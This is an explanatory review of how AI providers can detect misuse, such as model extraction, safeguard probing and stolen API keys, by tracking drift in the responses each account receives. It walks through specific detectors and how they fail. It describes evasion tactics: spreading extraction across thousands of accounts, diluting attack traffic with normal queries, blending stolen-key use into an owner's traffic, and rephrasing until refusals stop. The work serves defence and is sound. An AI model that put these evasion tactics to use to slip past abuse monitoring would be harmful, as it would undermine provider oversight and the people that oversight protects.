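# Drift in a single user's response distribution as a signal of LLM misuse

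## What a response distribution is and what counts as drift

A large language model (LLM) is a program that answers written requests with text or computer code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run the most capable models on their own machines, and customers reach them through a chat page or an API, which lets other software send requests. The provider can record every response and use those records to work out what mix of responses each customer receives and whether that mix has changed over weeks or months. A change may have a harmless cause, such as a new project, or it may mean that someone has begun to copy the model, test its safeguards, or gather the parts of something harmful one at a time.

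Providers attribute requests to accounts, which are logins or API keys. One person may hold many accounts, and a whole company may share one. Someone other than the owner can also use a key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who worked with a stolen key for about three weeks. Outside researchers often don't have login data. Many of them use WildChat, a public log of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, and treat each scrambled IP address in it as an account. This method counts everyone in an office that shares an address as one user, and counts a person who changes networks as two.

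### The response distribution

In March, a hypothetical small software firm's account receives 1,500 responses from the model, which the provider sorts into 900 pieces of code, 570 pieces of prose and 30 refusals. The account's response distribution for March is the relative frequency of each kind: 60% code, 38% prose and 2% refusals. A real monitor would use finer categories.

The window is the stretch of time, or the run of consecutive requests or responses, that a detector examines at once. In this example, it is March. A larger window makes it easier to distinguish a real change from chance. If each response had an independent 2% chance of being a refusal, the count in 1,500 responses would typically differ from 30 by about five, so a month with 60 refusals would stand out. In a window of 100 responses, the expected count is two, and four or more would occur by chance in about one window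 in seven. Real counts vary more than this because refusals cluster when a user rephrases and tries again.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports the same limit for requests. When attackers supplied one request in twenty, the detector flagged 1.2% of windows of 100 requests and 74.4% of windows of 1,500.

### Two reasons for the mix to change

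The responses an account receives depend on what the user asks and on how the model answers. In symbols,

$$R_t(y) = \sum_x q_t(x)\, p_t(y \mid x)$$

where $t$ is the window, $x$ a kind of request and $y$ a kind of response. $R_t(y)$ is the share of responses of kind $y$. The user's mix of requests is $q_t(x)$, and $p_t(y \mid x)$ is the model's behaviour: the probability that it answers a request of kind $x$ with a response of kind $y$. A "request" has to cover everything the model receives, earlier turns of the conversation included. Otherwise a user who coaxes the model into compliance over twenty messages would look like a model that had grown laxer.

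Suppose 60% of the firm's requests ask for code and always get it, and 36% ask for writing and always get prose. The other 4% are sensitive, such as questions about how a known piece of malware works. The model refuses half of these and answers the rest in prose, which gives the 60/38/2 split between code, prose and refusals. The table shows what happens when the user replaces some writing requests with sensitive ones, when the provider changes how strictly the model treats sensitive requests, or both.

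| What changed since March | Sensitive requests | Share of these that the model refuses | Code | Prose | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 50% | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| User | 8% | 50% | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 4% | 100% | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| User and stricter model | 8% | 100% | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| User and laxer model | 8% | 25% | 60% | 38% | 2% |

The response record is the same whether the user doubles their sensitive requests or the provider makes the model refuse all of them, so no statistical test can distinguish these cases from these three shares alone. If the user doubles their sensitive requests just as the model becomes half as likely to refuse them, the record does not change.

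A provider that keeps the requests as well can split the change between two windows $t$ and $u$ exactly:

$$R_u(y)-R_t(y)=\sum_x \big[q_u(x)-q_t(x)\big]\,\frac{p_t(y\mid x)+p_u(y\mid x)}{2}\;+\;\sum_x \frac{q_t(x)+q_u(x)}{2}\,\big[p_u(y\mid x)-p_t(y\mid x)\big]$$

The sum on the left is the user's part, and the sum on the right is the model's. Suppose the user's share of sensitive requests doubles from 4% to 8%, and the model goes from refusing half of them to refusing all of them. Refusals then rise by six percentage points. The user's part is the four-point rise in the sensitive share times the average refusal rate of 75%, or three points. The model's part is the 50-point rise in the refusal rate times the average sensitive share of 6%, also three points.

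The even split is partly a result of the averaging convention. Valuing the user's extra requests at March's refusal rate instead would attribute two points to the user and four to the model. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) uses the same averaging, but its formula for change in the conditional distribution adds up absolute differences, so movements in opposite directions cannot cancel.

In machine learning, the general problem is called concept drift. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) writes the joint distribution of inputs and labels as $P_t(X,y)=P_t(X)\,P_t(y\mid X)$ and says that change can come from the inputs, the conditional distribution, or both. The interesting case for misuse is what *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls pure covariate drift, in which the inputs change because the user has changed, while the conditional distribution stays the same because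 the model has not. A provider has an advantage that the general theory does not assume, because the conditional distribution is the behaviour of its own model and it knows the date of every update it makes.

Two things make the formula harder to interpret in practice. First, the model may not behave the same way for everyone on a given day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that some providers may switch to lighter models at peak hours or serve different variants for different queries. Second, users react to the model. A refusal prompts a second attempt, and a new release attracts new kinds of work, so a change in $p_t$ can change $q_t$. The split is still arithmetically correct, but it does not identify what caused the changes.

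### Drift, deviation and "model drift"

Drift is a change in one account's response distribution relative to that account's own past. Deviation is a difference between one account's distribution and those of other accounts in the same period. A detector compares the window of responses it is testing with a baseline of earlier or benign data, and the choice of baseline determines whether it measures drift or deviation.

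Fraud detection has long made this distinction. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, observed that a bank can derive the behaviour it expects from a customer's past use of the account or extrapolate it from similar accounts. Some cardholders keep one card for petrol and another for the supermarket, so a grocery purchase on the petrol card is unusual for that card even though it is ordinary for the population. Weston, Hand and colleagues (2017), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, contrast individual profiling with peer group analysis, which falls between comparing an account with its own history and comparing it with the whole population. It identifies accounts that have behaved alike and flags one whose behaviour diverges from the rest.

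Measures of deviation and drift can easily give different results for the same LLM account. A security consultancy that gets 15% refusals every month deviates strongly from other users without drifting. If the invented software firm goes from 2% refusals to 4% on a service where 4% is typical, it has drifted, but a deviation detector will miss it because its new rate is typical.

A population's habits can also change while its individual members' habits stay the same. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a consumer chatbot, between April and September 2024. Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%. Individual users barely changed, and where they did, the population changed about three times as much. Most of the population's change came from new users with different habits. A user who had average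 habits in April and kept them would therefore have differed from the average by September without drifting.

That finding gives only limited support for comparing accounts with their own past, though a steady baseline does make a real change easier to see. Hicke and Tomlinson averaged over users, so opposite changes in two people would cancel out. They also sorted conversations by task and subject, not by the kind of response. And we can't infer much from a consumer chatbot about business accounts that send requests by API.

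Most people in the field use "model drift" to mean a change in the model's behaviour for everyone, which in the formula is a change in $p_t$. This is different from both drift and deviation as used here. Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes by sending a single letter to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracking the probabilities that each model assigned to the first word or word fragment of its response. They found 37 likely changes across seven providers. The method can detect a single step of further training, so some of these changes may have been far too small to affect the share of code or refusals in any user's responses.

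Other model updates change responses enough to matter. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns software developers that an unannounced update can make a model refuse requests it used to fulfil. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of real chat logs, found that the toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly level over time, while the toxicity of the assistant's responses dropped in June 2023. A monitor that looked only at responses could have mistaken this drop for an improvement in users' behaviour. Providers therefore have to remove the effect of their own updates before they draw conclusions from an account's drift.

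### Misuse and the two error rates

Extraction means collecting a model's outputs to reproduce its abilities. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call the original the target model and the copy the substitute model. Training another model on the collected outputs is called distillation, which is often legitimate. For example, AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

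Probing means sending many varied requests to learn which ones a model's safeguards make it refuse. According to *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), one sign of probing is a series of near-duplicates of a prompt the model has already refused. In the invented account, such a series would raise the share of refusals.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts or windows it flags, and its detection rate is the share of misusing accounts, windows or campaigns it flags. Liu and colleagues measured both rates by window. They reported a false-positive rate of 0.3%, with a detection rate of 100% for windows made up entirely of attackers' requests and 59% for windows in which attackers supplied 5% of the requests. Other studies count weeks or simulated attacks, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

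Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Bolton and Hand give the example of a detector that correctly classifies 99% of honest records and 99% of fraudulent ones. If one record in a thousand is fraudulent, only about nine of every hundred records it flags will be fraudulent.

### What the published evidence covers

Most published detectors monitor requests, and most measure deviation. Liu and colleagues' detector is typical. It represents each request as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two samples lie, between a window of requests and a pool of benign ones. The window may hold requests from one account or many. In both cases, the detector compares the window with benign traffic in general, so an account that had always been unusual would look much like one that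 became unusual last week.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) also uses only requests, and looks for groups of accounts that stand out from the general traffic of recent weeks. Khilar notes that most deployed defences analyse one account at a time. In Khilar's tests, such monitors caught almost none of the campaigns that spread their requests over 50 accounts.

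Magnet (Isak and Dressman, 2026) is the closest thing to response monitoring. It is a detector designed to catch users who split a harmful project across separate conversations, and it reads only the assistant's outputs. For each conversation, a second model marks which harmful components from an expert's list the assistant has produced, and the system adds them to a running inventory for that user ID. In a test of 336 scenarios, Magnet detected 75.0% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each conversation on its own.

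But Magnet's inventory records what a user has obtained, not when or how often, so it doesn't give a distribution and cannot detect drift. A user who obtained one fake login page a year ago has the same entry as a user who has collected fifty a day since Tuesday. The attacks were also simulated and covered two kinds of harm.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This is a difference between two groups of accounts, and better detection may have contributed to it. The analysis used only one summary per account, so it provides little evidence about how a single user's response distribution changes over time.

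No published study appears to have tracked the responses that individual accounts receive from a deployed LLM before and after misuse begins. Liu and colleagues say that response information is one of the signals their detector does not use, and they list monitoring that uses time and account information as future work.

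## How extraction, probing and stolen accounts change the responses an account receives

No one seems to have followed accounts from before misuse to after it, so the best available evidence is what AI companies and security firms have published about the misuse they caught. They mostly report requests, numbers of accounts and bills, so we usually have to infer how the responses changed. The campaigns they caught may also have been more conspicuous than the ones they missed.

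### Extraction

A company that wants to train its own model on another model's outputs needs many good examples of the abilities it is copying, so its accounts should receive many responses in a few valuable subjects, such as coding. The responses should share a format, because a program has to read them, and many should be long, because worked steps make useful training data. These patterns should appear as soon as the collecting software starts running.

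In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting the abilities of its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The prompts were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities, mainly coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

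In September, Anthropic made further accusations, the largest against Alibaba. It says Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July and used such material to train its Qwen models. The campaign was close to what one would expect from extraction. It targeted software engineering and other long tasks, and the responses shared one layout, with written reasoning before the final answer.

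These are one company's allegations against its competitors. Anthropic says it identified the firms in the February case from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Press reports such as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* repeat Anthropic's counts, so they aren't independent confirmation. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a 10 June letter, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Fortune (2026) linked the February accusations to an argument about where standard industry practice begins.

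Even if every allegation is true, several of the campaigns would have produced responses quite different from those in Alibaba's campaign. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and the response to such a request may be little more than a score. Zhipu, another company Anthropic named in September, used Claude partly to judge other models' outputs and to clean up transcripts it had already collected. A monitor tuned to long worked answers could miss much of this activity.

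Extraction can also cover many subjects. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini models. Google thinks the aim was to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, across a wide variety of tasks. If so, counting responses by language could have shown an unusual concentration even if the mix of subjects looked normal.

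Moonshot's alleged conduct in the September report fits the expected pattern even less. Anthropic says Moonshot ran a relay, forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude through accounts it controlled. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, but Moonshot showed them Claude's responses and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The responses were about whatever Kimi's customers asked, so they needn't have shared a subject or a format.

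### How many responses each account receives

A campaign of millions of exchanges may still send very few through any one account. The table divides the reported exchanges evenly among the accounts and days. The last column shows how long an average account would take to receive 1,500 responses, the larger of the two window sizes in Liu and colleagues' tests.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day | Days to reach 1,500 |
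|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | 860 | 2 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 | 5 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 | 59 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | 13 | 113 |
| Moonshot's relay | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 | 269 |

The second Alibaba row comes from the June letter that Reuters saw, and the other rows come from Anthropic's September report. The two Alibaba totals cover overlapping periods and perhaps different activity, so they shouldn't be added together.

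These rough averages probably understate how many responses an active account received. Operators replace accounts as the provider bans them, so many of the 25,000 in the June letter may have lasted only a few days. If 3,500 of them had been active on a typical day, each would have received about 180 responses that day instead of 26. Anthropic says that Zhipu rotated through its 273 accounts, which also suggests that only some were in use at any one time.

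A monitor that examines one account at a time could plausibly have detected Alibaba's peak and Zhipu's campaign, because hundreds of similar responses a day provide ample data. But volume alone would be weak evidence of misuse, since a busy software company can receive far more than 860 responses a day for ordinary reasons.

Xiaomi's accounts would have been much harder to spot. Each received about 270 responses in 20 days, and Anthropic says Xiaomi produced many of them by replaying its own users' conversations and coding sessions through Claude. Moonshot's relay accounts averaged 56 responses each over ten days. A monitor probably could not have identified them by examining one account at a time and looking only at its responses. Relays also mix traffic from unrelated customers, which makes detection harder.

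The February totals work out at about 670 exchanges per account, but Anthropic gave no dates from which to calculate a daily rate. Google did not say how many accounts took part in the campaign it reported. 100,000 prompts would be much easier to notice from one account than from 5,000 accounts sending 20 each. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time, but does not say whether they relied on the wording of the prompts, the responses or the behaviour of the accounts.

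### Probing

When a user starts probing, refusals should rise sharply within minutes or hours. If one wording works, the user will probably keep using it, so refusals should fall again while the model continues to produce material it previously refused to provide.

Suppose that in April someone at the invented software firm adds 200 probing requests to the usual 1,500, all in one day, and the model refuses 190 of them. Refusals rise from 2% of the month's responses in March to 12.9% in April. They make up about three-quarters of the responses on the day of the probing, because the firm normally receives only about 50 a day. In May the same person adds 200 requests in the wording that worked, and the model answers them all. Refusals fall to 1.8% of the month's responses. A monitor that tracked only refusals would rate the account as safer in May than in March, although the account was now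 receiving the forbidden material.

Anthropic reports that an unnamed AI company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to try to obtain Claude's internal reasoning, the working that the model does before it answers. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority. The company then ran a larger extraction campaign using the techniques that had worked.

As expected, many failures came first, followed by heavy use of a few successes. But every request used a different technique, which fits poorly with the idea that probing consists of near-duplicate requests. Monitoring responses could work better than monitoring requests here, because a model's refusals tend to resemble one another even when the requests do not. That requires failed attempts to produce refusals. If Claude answered the question but left out its reasoning, the share of refusals would not have changed. Anthropic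 does not say which of these happened, how many accounts took part or how long the test lasted.

Refusals can fall because the user has got past the safeguards or because the user has given up. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to extract cyber abilities from Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards in that area than Anthropic's other models. Zhipu eventually switched to an older Claude model and another company's model. Refusals on the Fable account would then have fallen even though the safeguards had worked. To tell which happened, a provider has to check whether the responses now contain what the model had been refusing to give.

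Refusals can also stay high throughout an account's life. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that UNC795, a hacking group based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create things that broke Google's policies. If the group mixed these attempts with ordinary coding from its first week, its account would have had more refusals than most, but its responses would not have drifted.

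Other users hardly probe. Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator changed the framing and continued. One refusal among daily requests for news scripts would not noticeably change the account's monthly refusal rate.

### Stolen keys

A thief rarely wants the same things from a model as the key's owner, so theft should suddenly change both the number and the kind of responses the account receives.

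Theft can greatly increase the number of responses an account receives. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant found that someone supplying stolen keys to a resale service had made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. That is about 17 a second, and the invented software firm would need nearly 28 years to receive as many responses. Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which attackers connected a stolen credential to a resale service within minutes.

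Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports a similar case, which a developer described on Reddit. A team of three in Mexico usually spent about $180 a month on AI services. After someone obtained their key in February, they received a bill of $82,314 for two days. The article's figure of a 455-fold increase compares those two days with a full month; per day, spending rose nearly 7,000-fold.

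Bills show how much an account is used but little about the kind of responses it receives. Resale should make those responses more varied because, according to Unit 42, many customers of resale services are developers looking for cheap access. A key that had served one application would start to return responses to unrelated requests from many people. The resold responses may all look harmless, so a provider that searched only for dangerous content could miss the theft. Extraction should usually make an account's responses less varied.

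In other cases the thief's work is plainly different from the owner's. Anthropic says an attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks, partly to attack a French retail chain and develop an online shop for stolen payment cards. The key came from a business that had suffered an earlier break-in. That business probably hadn't received similar responses before the theft.

The owner of a stolen key can still miss a very large change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a key stolen in March 2026, and the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks (METR, 2026). METR's staff were used to heavy traffic and to usage-limit errors, many of them spurious. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so they had no growing bill to alert them. METR was monitoring its own usage and does not report what the provider's monitoring detected.

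Monitoring responses might have worked better than METR's usage dashboard, since the thief's work could have differed from model evaluations even where the volume of use was not unusual. But evaluations cover a very wide range of tasks, and a new kind of response is hard to detect in an account with such a varied history. METR also does not say what the thief used the model for.

Some thieves also avoid visibly changing an account's traffic. Help Net Security describes a group that collected keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. Anthropic reports that a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys, and spread the work across the keys so that it blended with the owners' traffic.

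The effect of blending is easy to calculate. If a thief is responsible for a share $a$ of the responses sent to a key, the combined distribution is

$$R_{\text{key}}(y)=(1-a)\,R_{\text{owner}}(y)+a\,R_{\text{thief}}(y)$$

The share of responses in category $y$ therefore changes by $a\,[R_{\text{thief}}(y)-R_{\text{owner}}(y)]$. A thief who supplies 5% of the traffic can shift any category's share by at most five percentage points, and usually by less.

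Suppose a thief adds 75 responses to the invented firm's usual 1,500, and all 75 are code for breaking into websites. Code's share rises from 60% to 61.9%. Chance alone would typically move that figure by about 1.3 points from month to month, so the increase would not stand out. If the provider counts attack code separately, and the firm has never received any, the same theft causes an obvious rise in that category, from zero to 4.8%.

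### Why an account created for misuse cannot drift

An account used only for extraction from the start has no earlier ordinary use to drift from. It receives the long coding answers or the rubric scores in its first week and still receives them in its tenth. A detector that measures deviation may catch it, but one that measures drift will register no change. The drift detector would register a change if the operator later began using the account for ordinary work.

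Drift cannot be the main defence against most of the extraction campaigns that Anthropic has described. These campaigns ran largely on fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Replacing accounts also keeps their histories short. A monitor that needs two months of data to establish a baseline could not do so for an account that lasts ten days.

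The responses an account receives can still change if it was opened for misuse, but the change may not reveal much. Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch could well have changed the responses MiniMax's accounts received. But many honest customers also switch when a new model comes out, so a drift alarm that day would have had an obvious innocent explanation.

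The responses a relay account receives may change constantly. Anthropic's September report describes a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application had legitimate scientific aims, but Anthropic considered the work relevant to weapons as well. An hour's work among so many messages would have barely changed the account's weekly response distribution, and the account's earlier responses were no guide to what that customer would normally ask for.

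Drift is more useful when an account has a real history and its use then changes abruptly. The clearest case is a stolen key. Responses should show a similar change when an owner sells or hands over the account, or turns to misuse after months of ordinary work. Anthropic found two influence operations run by advertising or marketing firms alongside their normal business. If such a firm had first used its account for client work, a sudden flow of fabricated news stories would have differed from its past responses. Anthropic does not report which kind of work came first.

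Detection also depends on whether the provider monitors each API key or the whole company. Unit 42 says thieves who take over a company's developer account can use it to create new API keys. Each new key starts with no history, so a monitor that tracks keys separately has nothing to compare it with. If the provider also keeps a record for the whole company, the new key's traffic appears as an abrupt change in that record, though a very large company's normal traffic could hide it.

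Drift would be useful again as a signal if extraction ran through stolen keys, because the accounts would have a history of legitimate use. Anthropic says the services that supply extraction campaigns often use stolen credentials as well as fake accounts. In October 2026, attackers took API keys that some customers had stored with OpenCode, a maker of coding software, and used them to run up charges with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, OpenCode called this a large-scale distillation attack, but some experts said no one had shown that the thieves were using the keys for distillation. Some victims reported charges of only a few hundred dollars, which would be a sharp change for a hobbyist's account but might go unnoticed in a large company's.

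## Which properties of the responses to record

To compare two months of text usefully, a provider has to reduce each response to a few properties, such as its length, its subject or whether the model refused. A monitor will miss any change that those properties don't reflect.

### Why responses are worth recording

In theory, requests are the better record. As long as the model stays the same, the responses an account receives in two periods cannot differ more than the requests that produced them. This is the data-processing inequality. It holds for many measures of difference, and the proof is shortest for total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each category's share:

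$$\frac12\sum_y \big|R_u(y)-R_t(y)\big| = \frac12\sum_y\Big|\sum_x \big[q_u(x)-q_t(x)\big]\,p(y\mid x)\Big| \;\le\; \frac12\sum_x \big|q_u(x)-q_t(x)\big|$$

The left side cannot be larger than the right, because the probabilities of all possible responses to one request add up to one. It can be smaller, because an increase in one kind of request can offset a decrease in another when both lead to the same kind of response.

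Suppose the invented software firm's sensitive requests rise from 4% to 8% and it makes fewer writing requests. The requests change by four percentage points, but the responses change by only two, with refusals rising from 2% to 4% and prose falling from 38% to 36%. The responses change less because the model answers half the sensitive requests in prose, which the provider counts together with ordinary writing. If the provider counted prose about sensitive subjects separately, the responses would also change by four points, the most the inequality allows.

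However, the inequality compares complete records, which no monitor uses. A monitor sorts requests into categories or summarises them as numbers, which can lose more information than recording responses would.

Responses are often easier to sort than requests. Refusals, for example, resemble one another even when the requests do not. Using fewer categories also reduces noise. If an account's habits stay the same and it receives 1,500 responses in each of two months, chance alone produces a total variation distance between the months of about two percentage points with three equally common categories, and about 25 points with 300. A change spread over many of those 300 categories could easily go unnoticed, although a jump in one rare category might still stand out.

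Responses also show what the user obtained. A user who requests malware gets nothing if the model refuses. Users can disguise a request more easily than its result. Isak and Dressman point out that someone can make a worrying question look innocent by claiming to be a student researching it for a class. The output still has to contain whatever the user needs. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the disguise works when the software that reads the requests misclassifies them. Software that reads responses can make mistakes too, for example if the user asks for the output in an unusual format.

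### What a provider could record

The table lists the main candidates.

| Property | What a change could reveal | What it could miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Collection of long worked answers | Extraction of short outputs, such as rubric scores | A published rule, without error rates |
| Refusal rate | Failed attempts at probing | Probing that has succeeded | Little testing on its own |
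| Topic | A stolen or resold key | Misuse within the account's usual subject | Tests within single conversations |
| The model's uncertainty | Artificial or unusual inputs | Extraction with ordinary requests | Tests on image classifiers |
| Compliance over a conversation | A user wearing down refusals | A user whom the model never refuses | Tests within single conversations |
| Share of the model's abilities covered | Copying of the whole model | Copying of one ability | Tests on image models |

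*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, a position paper from February 2026, proposes logging several of these but reports no experiments. It suggests measuring how varied each user's responses are and treating unusually low variety as a sign of extraction. The measure it suggests, Self-BLEU, scores how many short sequences of words each response shares with the user's other responses. This might detect an extraction campaign whose responses all follow one layout, but it would also flag a legitimate program that repeatedly fills in the same form.

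The paper also proposes giving every turn of a conversation a safety score and watching for a decline. Its third proposal is to log responses in which the model was unusually confident about a rare or complex input, because the model may be reproducing memorised training data.

### Length

Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, has published a rule called *AWS Bedrock Claude excessive use of tokens* for companies that use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. For each user, the rule computes the mean and standard deviation of response lengths in tokens (words or word fragments). It flags the user if the longest response exceeds the mean by more than two standard deviations.

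By default, Splunk's search runs every hour on one hour of logs. The user's baseline, which Splunk describes as historical, therefore covers the same hour as the window and includes the long response that triggers the rule.

A rule that flags a user when any response is more than two standard deviations longer than the mean will often flag innocent users. If lengths follow a bell curve, each response has a 2.3% chance of exceeding that threshold, so the chance that at least one of 100 responses does is $1-0.977^{100}$, or about 90%. Real lengths probably include more very long responses than a bell curve would, which makes a false alarm even more likely.

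The rule has no stated minimum number of responses, but five or fewer can't trigger it, because no value in a set that small can lie more than two sample standard deviations above the mean. An innocent user with ten responses has about a 12% chance of triggering it, so the rule mostly identifies users with many responses.

It can also miss bulk extraction, which is one of the things Splunk designed it to find. Suppose a user's ordinary responses are all 200 tokens long, and a thief using the same key receives 4,000-token responses. Once the thief's responses make up at least a fifth of the hour's total, they raise the mean and standard deviation so much that none of them exceeds the threshold.

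Splunk ships the rule switched off. When a company turns it on, a match adds a risk event to the user's record but does not raise an alert by itself. Splunk warns that large summarising jobs, automated work with variable lengths and users with little history can cause false positives. The rule may be useful as one weak signal among many, but it doesn't measure drift, which would require comparing the current hour with earlier days or weeks.

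### Topic and compliance during a conversation

Some users lead a model from a harmless subject to a harmful one in small steps, or rephrase a request until the model stops refusing. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this Conversational Risk Accumulation and measure it with three signals:

- Topic drift is the distance between the conversation's opening purpose and its current state, after software has converted both to numbers that represent meaning.
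- Information accumulation adds up what the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place, with more weight for sensitive details.
- The compliance signal fits a straight line to the model's refusals over the last six turns and rises as refusals become rarer.

The signals were tested on 1,200 artificial conversations, each with eight user messages. Half were harmful, and half were harmless conversations on matching topics. On the 240 conversations held out for the final test, a weighted average of the three signals had an AUROC of 0.598. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a threshold chosen to catch 90% of harmful conversations, the average flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

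Results varied greatly by type of attack. The AUROC was 1.000 for conversations in which the user wore down the model's refusals and 0.985 for those that split a forbidden request into parts. For conversations that gathered private facts about someone, it was 0.159, far worse than guessing. The harmless conversations in that group were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and they mentioned more names and places than the harmful ones. An account that began ordinary biographical research could be mistaken for a harmful one for the same reason.

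Compliance may be the most useful of the three signals. When Mishra and colleagues searched for the best weights on a larger set with five types of attack and more varied wording, the top combination gave compliance 95% of the weight and reached an AUROC of 0.784. But their software recognises refusals mainly by keywords, and on 200 turns it agreed with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, only 11.5% of the time. The signal also works only if the model refuses at first, because a model that helps from the first message shows no decline in refusals.

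A small neural network that combined the three signals with five other measurements did much better, with an AUROC of 0.993. Its score fell to 0.829 on paraphrased versions of the test conversations, so part of its success came from learning their original wording. A version trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and paraphrased conversations.

Unfamiliar attacks were a bigger problem. The original network was trained on two types of paraphrased attack and tested on the third, with each type left out in turn. It scored 0.914 on attacks that wore down refusals, 0.161 on split requests and 0.076 on the gathering of private facts. On conversations written by people, the network still ranked attacks well (AUROC 0.919), but the threshold chosen on artificial conversations caught only 20.7% of the attacks.

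GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, achieved a perfect AUROC on the artificial conversations when given the whole transcript, at a cost of about $0.0003 per conversation. A provider that can afford to have a model read the text may learn more than it would from a few summary numbers. None of these tests followed an account from one conversation to the next, so we don't know how the signals would change as a user turned to misuse over several weeks.

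### How hard the model finds the inputs

Image classifiers, which give each picture a label such as "cat", provide the best-tested example of using a model's uncertainty to detect extraction. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, score how hard each picture is for the classifier. The method works as follows:

1. The provider saves copies of the classifier at intervals during its training. One version of HODA uses 11 copies and a cheaper version uses five.
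2. When an account submits a picture, every copy labels it. The picture's score is the number of the first copy, counting from zero, after which the label no longer changes. If five copies answer "dog, cat, cat, cat, cat", the score is 1. Easy pictures have low scores because even early copies settle on the final label.
3. The provider adds the score to a histogram for that account. It needs to store only five or 11 counts, and can discard the pictures.
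4. After a set number of pictures, such as 100, the provider compares the account's histogram $H_u$ with a normal histogram $H_n$, the average of 40,000 random samples of normal pictures.
5. It flags the account if the distance between them is larger than the distance for any of those normal samples.

The comparison uses Pearson distance, which is one minus the correlation between the two histograms:

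$$d(H_n,H_u)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H_n,H_u)}{\sigma_{H_n}\,\sigma_{H_u}}$$

The distance between the histograms ranges from 0, when they have the same shape, to 2, when one is high wherever the other is low. The method relies on attackers having few pictures like the classifier's training data, so they have to use pictures of other things or generate artificial ones. Few of these are easy to classify.

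Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 innocent users and 10,000 attackers for each of four attacks on two classifiers. With 100 pictures per account, the 11-copy version caught every attacker and had a false-positive rate of 0.02%. The five-copy version caught 93.8% to 100% of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.01% to 0.02%.

These false-positive rates were low partly because the innocent users' pictures came from the same collection as the normal samples. When innocent users sent pictures from another collection, showing the same kinds of object, the rate rose to 5.27%. A higher threshold would have removed almost all of these false alarms without missing many attacks, but the provider would first have had to learn that these users were innocent.

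Attackers can also dilute their traffic with normal queries. When 90% of an attacker's pictures were normal, two of the attacks on one classifier escaped reliable detection even with 4,000 pictures per account. The attacker had to send ten times as many pictures, because only a tenth of them served the attack.

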